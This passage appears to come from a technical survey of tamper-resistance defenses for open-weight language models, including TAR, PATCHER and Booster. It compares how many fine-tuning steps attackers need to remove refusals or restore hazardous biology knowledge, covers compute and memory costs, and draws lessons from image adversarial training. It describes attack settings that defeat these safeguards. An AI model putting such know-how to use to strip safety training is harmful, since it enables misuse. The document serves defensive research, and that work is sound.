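Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses, Booster and another project's version of TAR, against a weakened LoRA attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Tuning lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82. This fits the idea of a limited horizon, but the stronger attack also used far more harmful data, so its length may not be the main reason for the higher scores.

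Rosati and colleagues measured how many steps an attacker needs. They took published models and updated all the weights on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP, six at a time, until accuracy on 255 other questions passed 60%. They stopped after 510 steps if the attack hadn't succeeded. The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds:

| Learning rate | No defense | RMU | GradDiff | TAR |
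|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 | over 510 | over 510 | over 510 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 40 | 223 | 126 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 | 33 | 90 | 76 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 | 23 | 50 | 66 |

At the four higher learning rates, the attack took three to seven times as long against TAR as against the undefended model. GradDiff, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks, did about as well, although its average of 223 comes from runs that varied widely. At the lowest rate, TAR resisted the attack best, with a final accuracy of 31%, compared with 44% for GradDiff and 56% for RMU.

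These results look much worse than TAR's own, in which most 500-step attacks at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $4 \times 10^{-5}$ left the model near random guessing. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Tamirisa and colleagues' attackers trained on passages of text, while Rosati and colleagues' attacker trained on questions in the same format as the test. A TAR model that has trouble giving valid answers could learn to give them from such questions, and its score would then reflect whatever knowledge it had kept. The number of steps a defense survives therefore depends on the attacker's data.

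For refusal, TAR hardly delayed the attack except at the lowest learning rate. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on BeaverTails until a classifier judged more than 60% of the answers harmful. At the four higher learning rates, this took 103, 76, 76 and 46 steps on a TAR model and 96, 76, 63 and 40 on an undefended one. At $10^{-6}$, the undefended model passed the threshold after 293 steps, while the TAR model had reached only 58% after 2,597.

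### Choosing K

The available evidence favours a larger $K$ for blocking knowledge, but it doesn't establish a general rule relating $K$ to the length of attack a model can resist. A defender has to measure that relationship for a particular model and dataset, starting from the attack that the safeguard must withstand.

Suppose the defender wants the model to withstand a 500-step attack and has enough compute for 48,000 simulated steps in total. That allows 6,000 updates with $K = 8$, 750 with $K = 64$ or 375 with $K = 128$. Training one model with each value of $K$ and attacking all three for 500 steps would separate the effect of $K$ from the effect of more training. The defender could then choose the most resistant model among those that remain useful enough.

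The simulated attacks don't all need to be the same length. In *learned optimisation*, where researchers train a small neural network to update the weights of other networks, they face the same problem of preparing for long runs with short ones. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe two common solutions. One is to start with short runs and lengthen them as training proceeds. The other is to draw the length at random from a distribution that favours short runs:

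$$p(K) \propto \frac{1}{K}$$

Drawing the attack length from a log-uniform distribution makes every doubling equally likely. For lengths between 8 and 512 steps, a sixth of the attacks would run for more than 256 steps, but the average would be only about 121.

Their own method saves the state from a late point in one run and sometimes starts the next run from it. They argue that without these restarts, most of the training would go to early steps that the network already handles well. With the same amount of computation, training converged faster for runs of both 2,000 and 10,000 steps. But restarting from late points too often made training unstable, and they needed an established optimiser to guide the network at first.

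A defender could adapt this by saving the change an attack had made to the weights, adding it to the updated model, and continuing the attack for another 64 steps. This would train the model against later parts of an attack without simulating the whole attack each time. The saved change would be slightly out of date, as it is when PATCHER reuses one.

A short horizon can also weaken the simulated attacker. Wu, Ren and Liao (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, used meta-learning to choose learning rates for ordinary training. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the chosen rates were several orders of magnitude too low for long training. MLAC also learns its attacker's learning rate from short runs, so it may prepare the model for an attacker whose learning rate is too low. A defender who tunes the simulated attacker should judge each setting by the damage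 it does over the full length of a real attack.

### Reporting results over the whole attack

A score at step 500 doesn't show whether the defense was about to fail at step 510. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout the attack. They also suggest doubling the number of attack steps, a check borrowed from research on manipulated inputs. If the attacker does better with the extra steps, the first attack was too short to measure the defense's limit.

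The number of steps also needs context, because it doesn't show how much data the attacker used. TAR's simulated attacker sees 4,096 passages in 64 steps, while Rosati and colleagues' attacker broke the TAR model in about the same number of steps with roughly 400 questions. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, compares earlier attacks by their number of distinct examples and batch size as well as their length. It also points out that some researchers ran attacks for much longer than was needed to succeed, so the length of a run doesn't show how long the defense held.

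The area under the recovery curve is one way to summarize resistance in a single number. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model and 1 is the model before unlearning. It averages the curve over the seven intervals, so a lower result means more resistance.

This average can hide a complete failure. Suppose one defense allows no recovery up to step 32 and full recovery by step 64, while another allows 20% recovery after the first step and no more. The first averages 0.07 and the second 0.19, so the first looks better even though its attacker has recovered everything. Reporting the number of steps to a fixed level of harm, as Rosati and colleagues do, avoids this problem. If an attack never reaches that level, the result should be reported as "more than 510 steps", along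 with the final score.

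## Computing and memory costs, and how to cut them

A simulated attack is a complete fine-tuning run, and TAR starts a new one before every update of the defended model. TAR's compute use is easiest to estimate by counting gradient computations, each a forward and a backward pass through the model on one batch of text.

### An estimate for TAR

One TAR update takes 81 gradient computations: 64 for the simulated attack, 16 for the tamper-resistance loss and one for the retain loss. Training for 750 updates therefore takes 60,750, about 120 times the 500 needed for one of the test attacks.

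This count assumes one simulated attack per update, because Tamirisa and colleagues treat a single 64-step run as 16 attacks of different lengths. Running those attacks separately, with 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps, would take 544 attack steps per update instead of 64 and make the whole procedure about seven times as long. Measuring the loss at every fourth step instead of every step saves another 48 gradient computations per update.

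To turn the count into hours, we can use a common rule of thumb, which puts a gradient computation at six arithmetic operations per weight and token. We assume that every batch contains 64 passages of 256 tokens, the length limit for the Camel passages, and that an A100 GPU reaches 40% of its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second:

| Task | Gradient computations | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
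| One TAR update | 81 | 0.14 |
| All 750 updates | 60,750 | 107 |
| One 500-step attack | 500 | 0.9 |
| All test attacks on the biology model (26 attacks, 3 seeds) | 39,000 | 68 |

On the eight A100s the researchers used, 107 GPU-hours is about 13 hours. The real run probably took longer, since the estimate leaves out Random Mapping and the time the GPUs spend exchanging data. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful reinforcement learning, gives a similar figure for the attacker, 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours for harmful fine-tuning.

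For a large developer, 107 GPU-hours is very little computation. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the same rule, pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 times as much computation as TAR. The last row of the table matters more for a research group, because testing one model thoroughly takes more than half as much computation as training it, and the group has to repeat both for every new idea.

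The ratio of 120 to 1 also overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the defender trains the model once while each attacker has to fine-tune it separately. But it understates the disadvantage if a successful attacker publishes the modified weights, because nobody else then has to repeat the fine-tuning.

For refusal, a defense can also add only a limited amount to the compute an attacker needs. *Token Buncher* puts instruction tuning from a pretrained model at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times the compute its attacks use. If breaking the safeguard took more than that, an attacker could instead train an unprotected base model of similar ability to follow instructions, if one were available.

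### Fitting the attack into memory

An exact meta-gradient requires the weights from every step of the attack. At two bytes per weight, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so 64 copies take about 1 TB, which is more than the eight A100s' combined 640 GB. The attacker's optimiser, AdamW, also keeps two running averages for each weight. Differentiating through its steps requires those as well, which brings the total to about 3 TB.

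A defender could avoid holding all 64 states at once by saving only every eighth and recomputing the seven in between when the backward calculation reaches them. About 16 states would then be in memory at a time. If each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients, an update with exact gradients takes the equivalent of 209 gradient computations, or 265 with the recomputed steps, compared with TAR's 81. By this estimate, exact gradients at this scale would be slow and awkward to program, but possible.

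With the first-order approximation, the defender can throw away each set of attacked weights as soon as it has contributed its gradient. The memory required then no longer depends on the length of the attack. At two bytes per number, the main items during a simulated attack are:

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights under attack | 16 GB |
| Their current gradient | 16 GB |
| The attacker's AdamW averages | 32 GB |
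| Starting weights, for returning to afterwards | 16 GB |
| Running total of the tamper-resistance gradients | 16 GB |
| Total | 96 GB |

Storing every value in four bytes would double these figures. Either way, one 80 GB GPU is too small, even without counting the intermediate results of each forward pass.

Tamirisa and colleagues therefore split the model across the eight GPUs, a technique called sharding. Each GPU stores an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimiser records, which reduces the 96 GB to 12 GB per GPU. The GPUs exchange pieces when they need a complete layer.

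TAR also saves memory when averaging the 16 loss measurements by computing each gradient immediately and adding it to a running total. Adding up the losses and running a single backward pass at the end works for a small model, but the software has to keep the intermediate results of all 16 forward passes until then. Each GPU adds up only its own eighth of the gradient, so this step needs no extra communication.

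The defender's optimiser, ScheduleFree AdamW, also stores values for every weight, but it isn't used during the attack. The researchers therefore move it to CPU memory before they create the attacker's optimiser, which starts afresh for each attack. For the refusal model, they also compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, so they don't have to keep a second 8-billion-parameter model in memory.

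Even with these measures, the instructions for TAR's code recommend at least eight 80 GB A100 GPUs for a model of this size, according to a copy listed by Ecosyste.ms.

### PATCHER: one attack, many updates

TAR discards its simulated attack after one update. PATCHER keeps the attack's displacement and trains against it many times. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes the procedure as a loop:

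1. The defender copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps, updating every weight.
2. The defender subtracts $\theta$ from the result to get the displacement $\delta$.
3. The defender updates $\theta$ 1,000 times, so that the model gives safe responses both with and without $\delta$ added to its weights.
4. The defender discards $\delta$ and starts again from the new weights.

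The whole training run consists of 15 such loops. Both stages use AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of four examples. Write $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the cross-entropy on safe responses to harmful requests. The loss in the third step is:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = w\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-w)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The weight $w$ is 0.5 by default. A higher value made the model more resistant, but training at $w = 1$ could become unstable and produce a model that gave incoherent answers.

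PATCHER reuses attacks, so it needs only 4,500 attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defender updates would take 4.5 million. Each update needs two gradient computations, one for each term of the loss, so the updates account for 30,000 of the 34,500 gradient computations.

The reuse works only if protection against one displacement carries over to the next. PATCHER's training curves suggest that it does. Over successive loops, the loss on safe responses rose more slowly during each new attack, even though the attacker drew new random batches each time. The attacker's loss also stayed higher than it did on a model with ordinary refusal training, although PATCHER's objective does not include this.

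### Measured training costs

PATCHER's developers measured the time and memory for several defenses. The second column is our count of gradient computations from the published settings:

| Method | Gradient computations | Hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 15,000 | 1.00 | 35.0 GB |
| Booster | 45,000 | 3.32 | 54.3 GB |
| TAR (250 updates) | about 20,000 | 2.50 | 70.6 GB |
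| PATCHER | 34,500 | 2.25 | 44.1 GB |
| PATCHER, parallel | – | 1.55 | 91.0 GB |

For ordinary training, Booster and PATCHER, the training time closely follows the number of passes through the model. Booster is the slowest method in the table, even though its simulated attack has only one step, because each update takes three passes. TAR took longer than its number of passes predicts, perhaps because it creates a new optimiser and moves the old one for every attack. Its preference loss also processes two answers instead of one. TAR's original refusal recipe uses 100 updates rather than 250 and batches of 64 rather than four, so the 2.5 hours measured here doesn't apply to it.

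The parallel version runs the attacker and the defender at the same time on separate GPUs. The defender publishes its weights every 1,000 updates. The attacker fine-tunes the latest version for 500 steps and returns the result. Meanwhile, the defender keeps training with the previous displacement, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

This shortens the wait but probably doesn't reduce total computing. If each process occupies one GPU for the full 1.55 hours, the run uses 3.1 GPU-hours, compared with 2.25 for the sequential version. The parallel version may also weaken the defense a little. After the standard attack, the attack success rate was 19.0% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 18.2% for the sequential version. On BeaverTails requests, it was 26.1%, compared with 18.1%.

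Finding good settings can take more computing time than a single training run. To tune Booster fairly, the developers searched over four step sizes and four loss weights. If they did a full training run for each of the 16 combinations, the search took about 53 hours for one small model.

### What PATCHER achieved

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The developers started from the base version and taught it to follow instructions, so that no earlier safety training would affect the comparison. The attacker then fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, first for ordinary refusal training and then for PATCHER, averaged over five seeds:

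| Source of the harmful examples | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 → 37.1 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 → 71.4 | 25.2 → 15.7 | 71.1 → 57.3 |

PATCHER's simulated attacker trained on BeaverTails, and PATCHER did best when the real attacker used different examples from the same dataset. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO, the dataset from TAR's refusal tests, PATCHER's advantage on AdvBench shrank to less than five points, which is within the variation between seeds. TAR, trained with batches of four instead of 64, did worse than ordinary refusal training in all nine comparisons.

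The improvement also depends heavily on who judges the answers. The judge in the main results was Qwen3-Max, and the developers had four other language models judge the BeaverTails attack as well. Averaged over the three test sets, the success rates were:

| Judge | Ordinary refusal training | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 38.2% | 16.9% |
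| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 35.1% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 27.6% | 11.5% |

PATCHER comes first under every judge, which its developers cite as support for their conclusion, but its lead over ordinary refusal training falls from 30 points to between three and six. A student labelled 650 answers by hand and agreed with about three-quarters or more of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" verdicts on each test set. That comparison doesn't separate the answers by defense, so it can't show whether Qwen3-Max judged the ordinary model too harshly. Until someone settles this, the 30-point lead is weak evidence of a large improvement.

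It is also uncertain how well PATCHER preserves a model's general ability. Its loss contains only responses to harmful requests, with no retain term to preserve performance on ordinary text. The only ability tests came after further fine-tuning, where PATCHER did at least as well as ordinary refusal training. For example, after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and Alpaca instructions, it scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for ordinary refusal training. Neither score is high, and neither shows how the model performed on release. Adding a retain term would require a third gradient computation per update and raise PATCHER's total computation by about 43%.

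### Where extra computation would help

PATCHER varied the length of the simulated attack and found that 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved rapidly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. The paper suggests that the gains fade because the simulated and real attackers use different data, so their training paths diverge as both attacks get longer. TAR's 64 steps aren't directly comparable, because its batches are 16 times as large. Its simulated attacker sees 4,096 passages in one run, while PATCHER's sees 1,200 examples in 300 steps.

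Shorter reuse looks like a better investment. The main results come from reusing each displacement 1,000 times, the cheapest and least effective of the three settings tested. The table shows the average success rate for each, along with the computation needed if the total stays at 15,000 updates:

| Updates per displacement | Displacements | Gradient computations | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
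| 1,000 | 15 | 34,500 | 20.9% |
| 500 | 30 | 39,000 | 14.1% |
| 200 | 75 | 52,500 | 13.1% |

Halving the reuse would add 13% to the computation and lower the attack's success rate by nearly seven percentage points. Reducing it from 500 to 200 adds much more computation but gives little further protection against this attack.

More frequent attacks could still be worthwhile because they can also cover more kinds of attacker. With 15 displacements, the defender can simulate at most 15 kinds, while TAR draws an attacker 750 times. PATCHER's default training uses only one kind, and its protection was limited when the real attacker differed. When that attacker raised the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the average attack success rate was 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary refusal training. With a different optimiser, RMSProp, the rates were 44.9% and 55.7%.

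PATCHER had no advantage against one attack that began with a preference loss, which makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. The attack reached 42.1% on PATCHER and 40.7% on the ordinary model. The developers also suggest simulating attacks with several losses. If 75 displacements covered 15 kinds of attacker, each kind would appear five times.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

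PATCHER also beat ordinary refusal training on two larger models, but by a smaller proportion. After the BeaverTails attack, it lowered the average success rate from 54.4% to 28.2% on Qwen3-4B (a 48% reduction) and from 76.8% to 46.0% on Llama3-8B (40%), compared with a 59% reduction on the smallest model. The three models differ in more than size, so these results don't establish a trend. Even with PATCHER, the attack on Llama3-8B succeeded for nearly half of all requests, which still gives an attacker a usable model.

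In the same experiments, PATCHER's developers repeatedly ran out of memory when they tried to train Llama3-8B with TAR, so they tested the released weights instead. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computing demands of larger models as a limitation of their method, and they note in the instructions for their code that it is untested on more than one machine.

If memory grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 840 GB instead of the 96 GB in the earlier estimate, which is too much for eight A100s to hold. The computation would grow to about 940 GPU-hours, still little for a company that can train such a model.

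Some large models need much less computation than their size suggests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. A gradient computation on it would therefore take less arithmetic than one on Llama-3-8B. But TAR would need about 1.4 TB of memory, because the defender has to store all the weights.

AntiDote trains only LoRA matrices, which takes far less memory for gradients and optimiser state than training all the weights. This helps explain how it could be tested on a model with 27 billion parameters.

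Outside testers have few defended models above 8 billion parameters to test. Hossain and colleagues extended their attacks to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but the five models with released defenses in their main comparison are all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It is therefore unknown whether 64 or 300 simulated steps would protect a much larger model as well as a small one. If larger models relearn harmful behaviour from fewer examples, the defender may need to simulate longer or more varied attacks, and the computing required would grow faster than the model's size.

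## What adversarial training on inputs teaches about training on weights

Researchers have trained image classifiers against simulated attacks since 2014, and others have been breaking the resulting defenses for almost as long. Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as a form of this adversarial training, so the failures of classifier defenses suggest which results on language models are likely to last. The lessons don't all carry over equally well, because an attack on a classifier changes only the image, while a fine-tuning attack changes the network itself.

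### How adversarial training works on images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a quick way to make one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel of an image $x$ with label $y$, then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

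$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM versions of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network with half of the loss coming from normal images and half from their FGSM versions, and the error fell to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%.

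Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$ to raise the loss, and the defender picks the weights to lower it. $S$ is usually a norm bound, such as allowing no pixel to change by more than $\epsilon$, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by taking several small FGSM steps from a random starting point and pulling any pixel that crosses the limit back to it.

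"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step attack. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 per step and 8 in total. The trained network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack.

In both papers, as in TAR, the attack changes when the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign function has no useful derivative, so training with FGSM can't account for that change. They also tried smoother attacks that let the training account for it, but these worked less well, perhaps because the resulting images were too easy to classify.

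Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify ignoring how the attack changes with the weights. If $\delta$ is the worst change in a fixed set, the gradient computed with $\delta$ held constant gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions hold only roughly for a real network, but their training loss fell steadily. A simulated fine-tuning attack is much further from meeting these conditions, because it lowers the attacker's loss instead of maximising the defender's, and the changes it can reach depend on the starting weights. The first-order approximation in TAR therefore has weaker theoretical support than the same approximation in adversarial training on images.

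### One-step training can collapse

A seven-step attack makes each training update about eight times as expensive, so a one-step attack is tempting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in both ways and tested them with 50-step PGD attacks, each restarted from 10 random points. The limit was again 8, and the table shows accuracy in percent:

| Simulated attack during training | Ordinary images | Under the 50-step attack |
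|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

In catastrophic overfitting, a network that is fairly robust at first loses all of its robustness within a couple of epochs. Around epoch 13 of a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a 10-step attack suddenly fell while accuracy under the one-step training attack suddenly rose. A defender who watched only the training attack would have seen an improvement.

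Wong and colleagues suspect that the collapse happens because the training attacks vary too little. A full step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly 8 or not at all, and the network learns to resist only those values. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to fall between those values. Later researchers found ways to prevent the collapse, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), those methods don't adequately explain how it happens.

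Going by this history, Booster and CTRAP should have trouble, because they simulate only a single harmful step. As expected, both became more harmful in every long attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran. But the researchers attacked only finished models, and their attacks differed from the simulated step in more than length, so the results don't show that a sudden collapse took place during training. TAR's early trouble with the cross-entropy loss is a closer match, because the loss rose only in the first few steps of the simulated attack.

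The table also shows that a short simulated attack can work. One step from a random point did nearly as well as seven steps, and Wong and colleagues conclude that a rough attack is enough if its examples cover the whole range of allowed changes. Booster's step always starts at the current weights and has the same length, much like the setting that collapsed. Testing a varied step length or a random nearby starting point would take little compute.

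Wong and colleagues could also detect a collapse with little compute, by running a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each epoch. A defender using TAR could run a 500-step attack after every 50 updates. That would add 7,500 gradient computations, about 12% of the total.

### Robustness to one attack may not extend to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against different kinds of change. One kind allows a small change to every pixel. Another limits only the total change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. The last column shows accuracy when the attacker can use whichever kind works better on each image:

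| Trained against | Small changes to all pixels | Attacker's choice of either kind |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 53.4% | 53.1% |

The transfer was lopsided, since the second network resisted both kinds moderately well after training against only one. The failure was even sharper for a network trained only on rotations and shifts, which scored 0% against small pixel changes.

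Tramèr and Boneh raised the score in the last column to 61.1% by training against both kinds of pixel change, using the stronger attack for each image. Two specialised networks would have scored at most 66.2%, which is 5.1 points higher. Training on the average of the two attacks gave a similar score of 59.4%. This mildly supports TAR's decision to minimise an average, although TAR's attackers differ in other ways.

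Training a network against each attack separately doesn't make it as robust to combinations of them. A network trained against small pixel changes and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that some conflicts between robustness to different attacks are unavoidable. In their example, one feature predicts the label well and many others each predict it weakly. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is robust to small changes to every feature but fails if the attacker rewrites the strong one. A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier does better than guessing.

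If adversarial training works the same way on weights as on inputs, a defense will fail against kinds of training missing from the simulation. TAR's weakness to LoRA and PATCHER's weakness to a higher learning rate both fit this prediction. There is less evidence that resisting one kind of attack must weaken resistance to another, since adding mixed-data attackers to TAR's training also made the model more resistant to the other attacks on average.

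### Defenses that only hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 in their paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the defenses stopped attacks mainly by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, which is called gradient masking. The misclassified images still existed, and an attacker only needed another way to find them. The researchers defeated six of these seven defenses completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely mainly on gradient masking, and it kept an accuracy of 47% under attack.

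Some of the defeated defenses cleaned up each image with an operation that had no usable derivative. Since the cleaned image looked much like the original, Athalye and colleagues treated the operation as if it changed nothing when they computed the gradient. This method is the straight-through estimator, which TAR uses on the defender's side. The gradients were slightly wrong, but over many steps they were good enough to break the defenses.

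They also say masking is likely if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attacker without access to the gradient beats one who has it, if random search finds examples that gradient descent missed, or if allowing a larger change to the input doesn't help the attacker.

Adversarial training can produce gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against three kinds of change to its input images, using strong multi-step attacks, and it appeared to resist all three. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixels below a brightness threshold. The gradient there was exactly zero, so PGD could not tell which way to change a pixel, but an attacker could cross the threshold by trying a large change.

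TAR's developers want the attacker's loss to plateau, but a plateau could work in the same way. The attack would stall while the knowledge stayed in the weights, and a different optimiser, learning rate or set of trainable weights might make the loss fall again. Kuo and colleagues therefore recommend testing open-weight safeguards with gradient-free attacks as well as fine-tuning.

On images, however, the defender wants no misclassified version of the picture to exist within the limit, so hiding one achieves nothing. Harmful versions of a language model always exist somewhere among the possible weights, and the defender can only make them harder to reach. Masking would therefore count as real protection if it made them harder to reach by every practical method. Mądry and colleagues compare their goal to cryptography, which also assumes an attacker with limited computing power. But a cipher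 has to resist every efficient attack, and most of the masking defenses of 2018 failed as soon as someone looked for a way around them.

### Tests that adapt to the defense

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) draws advice for testers from these failures. It mainly recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs to defeat a particular defense after studying how it works. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because their designers tuned them on other models. Testing only with the attack used in training is especially risky.

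*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defenses. The researchers read the paper on each defense, guessed why it might fail, and built attacks around their guesses. All thirteen defenses broke, according to a summary in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Many of the developers had tested their defenses seriously.

By this standard, TAR's 26 biology attacks are only partly adaptive. Even the attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR vary the settings of ordinary fine-tuning and don't use a new training objective designed to exploit its weaknesses. An adaptive attack on CTRAP might train on ordinary conversations alongside the harmful examples to keep the model from collapsing into repeated error messages.

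The step-doubling check that Zloczower and colleagues borrowed also comes from Carlini and colleagues, who see few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

The check needs some adjustment for weights. On images, the norm bound eventually stops the attack from improving, often within 100 to 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and with enough data and steps it becomes ordinary training, which should always succeed in the end. Carlini and colleagues' advice on unbounded image attacks fits this case better. They expect every such attack to succeed eventually, so they measure the size of the change it needed instead of the success rate. For a language model, the equivalent is the number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach a fixed level of harm, which Rosati and colleagues report.

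They also count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails, because averaging over attacks makes a defense look stronger than it is. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is the result of the strongest attack, against which TAR's biology model held up far worse than it did on average.

### Bounded changes to the weights

The min-max problem has a direct counterpart for weights, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the PATCHER paper, writes as:

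$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ L(\theta + \delta, x, y) \big]$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and adversarial weight perturbation use this idea with a small set $S$. SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Researchers developed SAM to help models perform well on new data by finding weights around which the loss stays low. SAM-unlearning and VAA apply the same idea to fine-tuning attacks, and Vaccine applies it to a model's activations. The PATCHER paper reports only marginal gains from SAM-inspired defenses against stronger changes to the weights.

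Danskin's theorem fits this bounded problem far better than it fits TAR, because the simulated attacker maximises the defender's own loss over a fixed set. But a real attacker can choose a $\delta$ outside that set. Removing the bound doesn't work either, because $\theta + \delta$ could then be any weights, including those of an undefended model. The maximum would be the same for every $\theta$, and the defender would have nothing to improve.

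Something else has to limit the attacker, such as the cap on computation that Tamirisa and colleagues assume. This cap makes the starting point matter again, but it is much less definite than a limit on pixel changes, because a better optimiser can get further in the same number of steps.

### What makes the defender's task harder or easier

The biggest disadvantage of training on weights is that there is no bound on how far an attack can move them. In Mądry and colleagues' training on inputs, seven steps of size 2 could move a pixel by 14, but the limit was 8, so the simulated attack could already reach the edge of the allowed region. This helps explain why lengthening the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy only from 50.0% to 45.8%. With TAR, a 500-step attack can move a weight nearly eight times as far as the simulated attack at the same learning rate, into regions the defender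 may never have tested.

Simulating the longer attacks also requires more computation. A TAR update takes about ten times as many gradient computations as an adversarial training update with seven-step PGD, yet TAR still simulates only a fraction of a real attack.

Simulated fine-tuning attacks are probably also a less reliable guide to the worst case than simulated attacks on inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, so one run gave a good estimate of the strongest gradient attack. The results of fine-tuning attacks on SOPHON varied widely between runs, so a defender who simulates one attack may miss a much stronger one.

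An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs it to stay useful, which helps the defender. CTRAP and SEAM are designed to exploit this by making the model break under harmful training. Image defenders have no counterpart to these methods, because an attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes. The advantage is limited, since harmful training doesn't always damage a model, as the long attack on Vaccine showed.

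An image attacker can also tailor a change to each picture, while a fine-tuning attacker normally needs one set of weights that works for every request. Fine-tuning also requires suitable data, but this hardly helps a defender who wants to preserve refusals, since a few harmful examples can remove them. The requirement could help much more with dangerous knowledge, because a language model can lack the facts an attacker wants, whereas a classifier can always output a wrong label.

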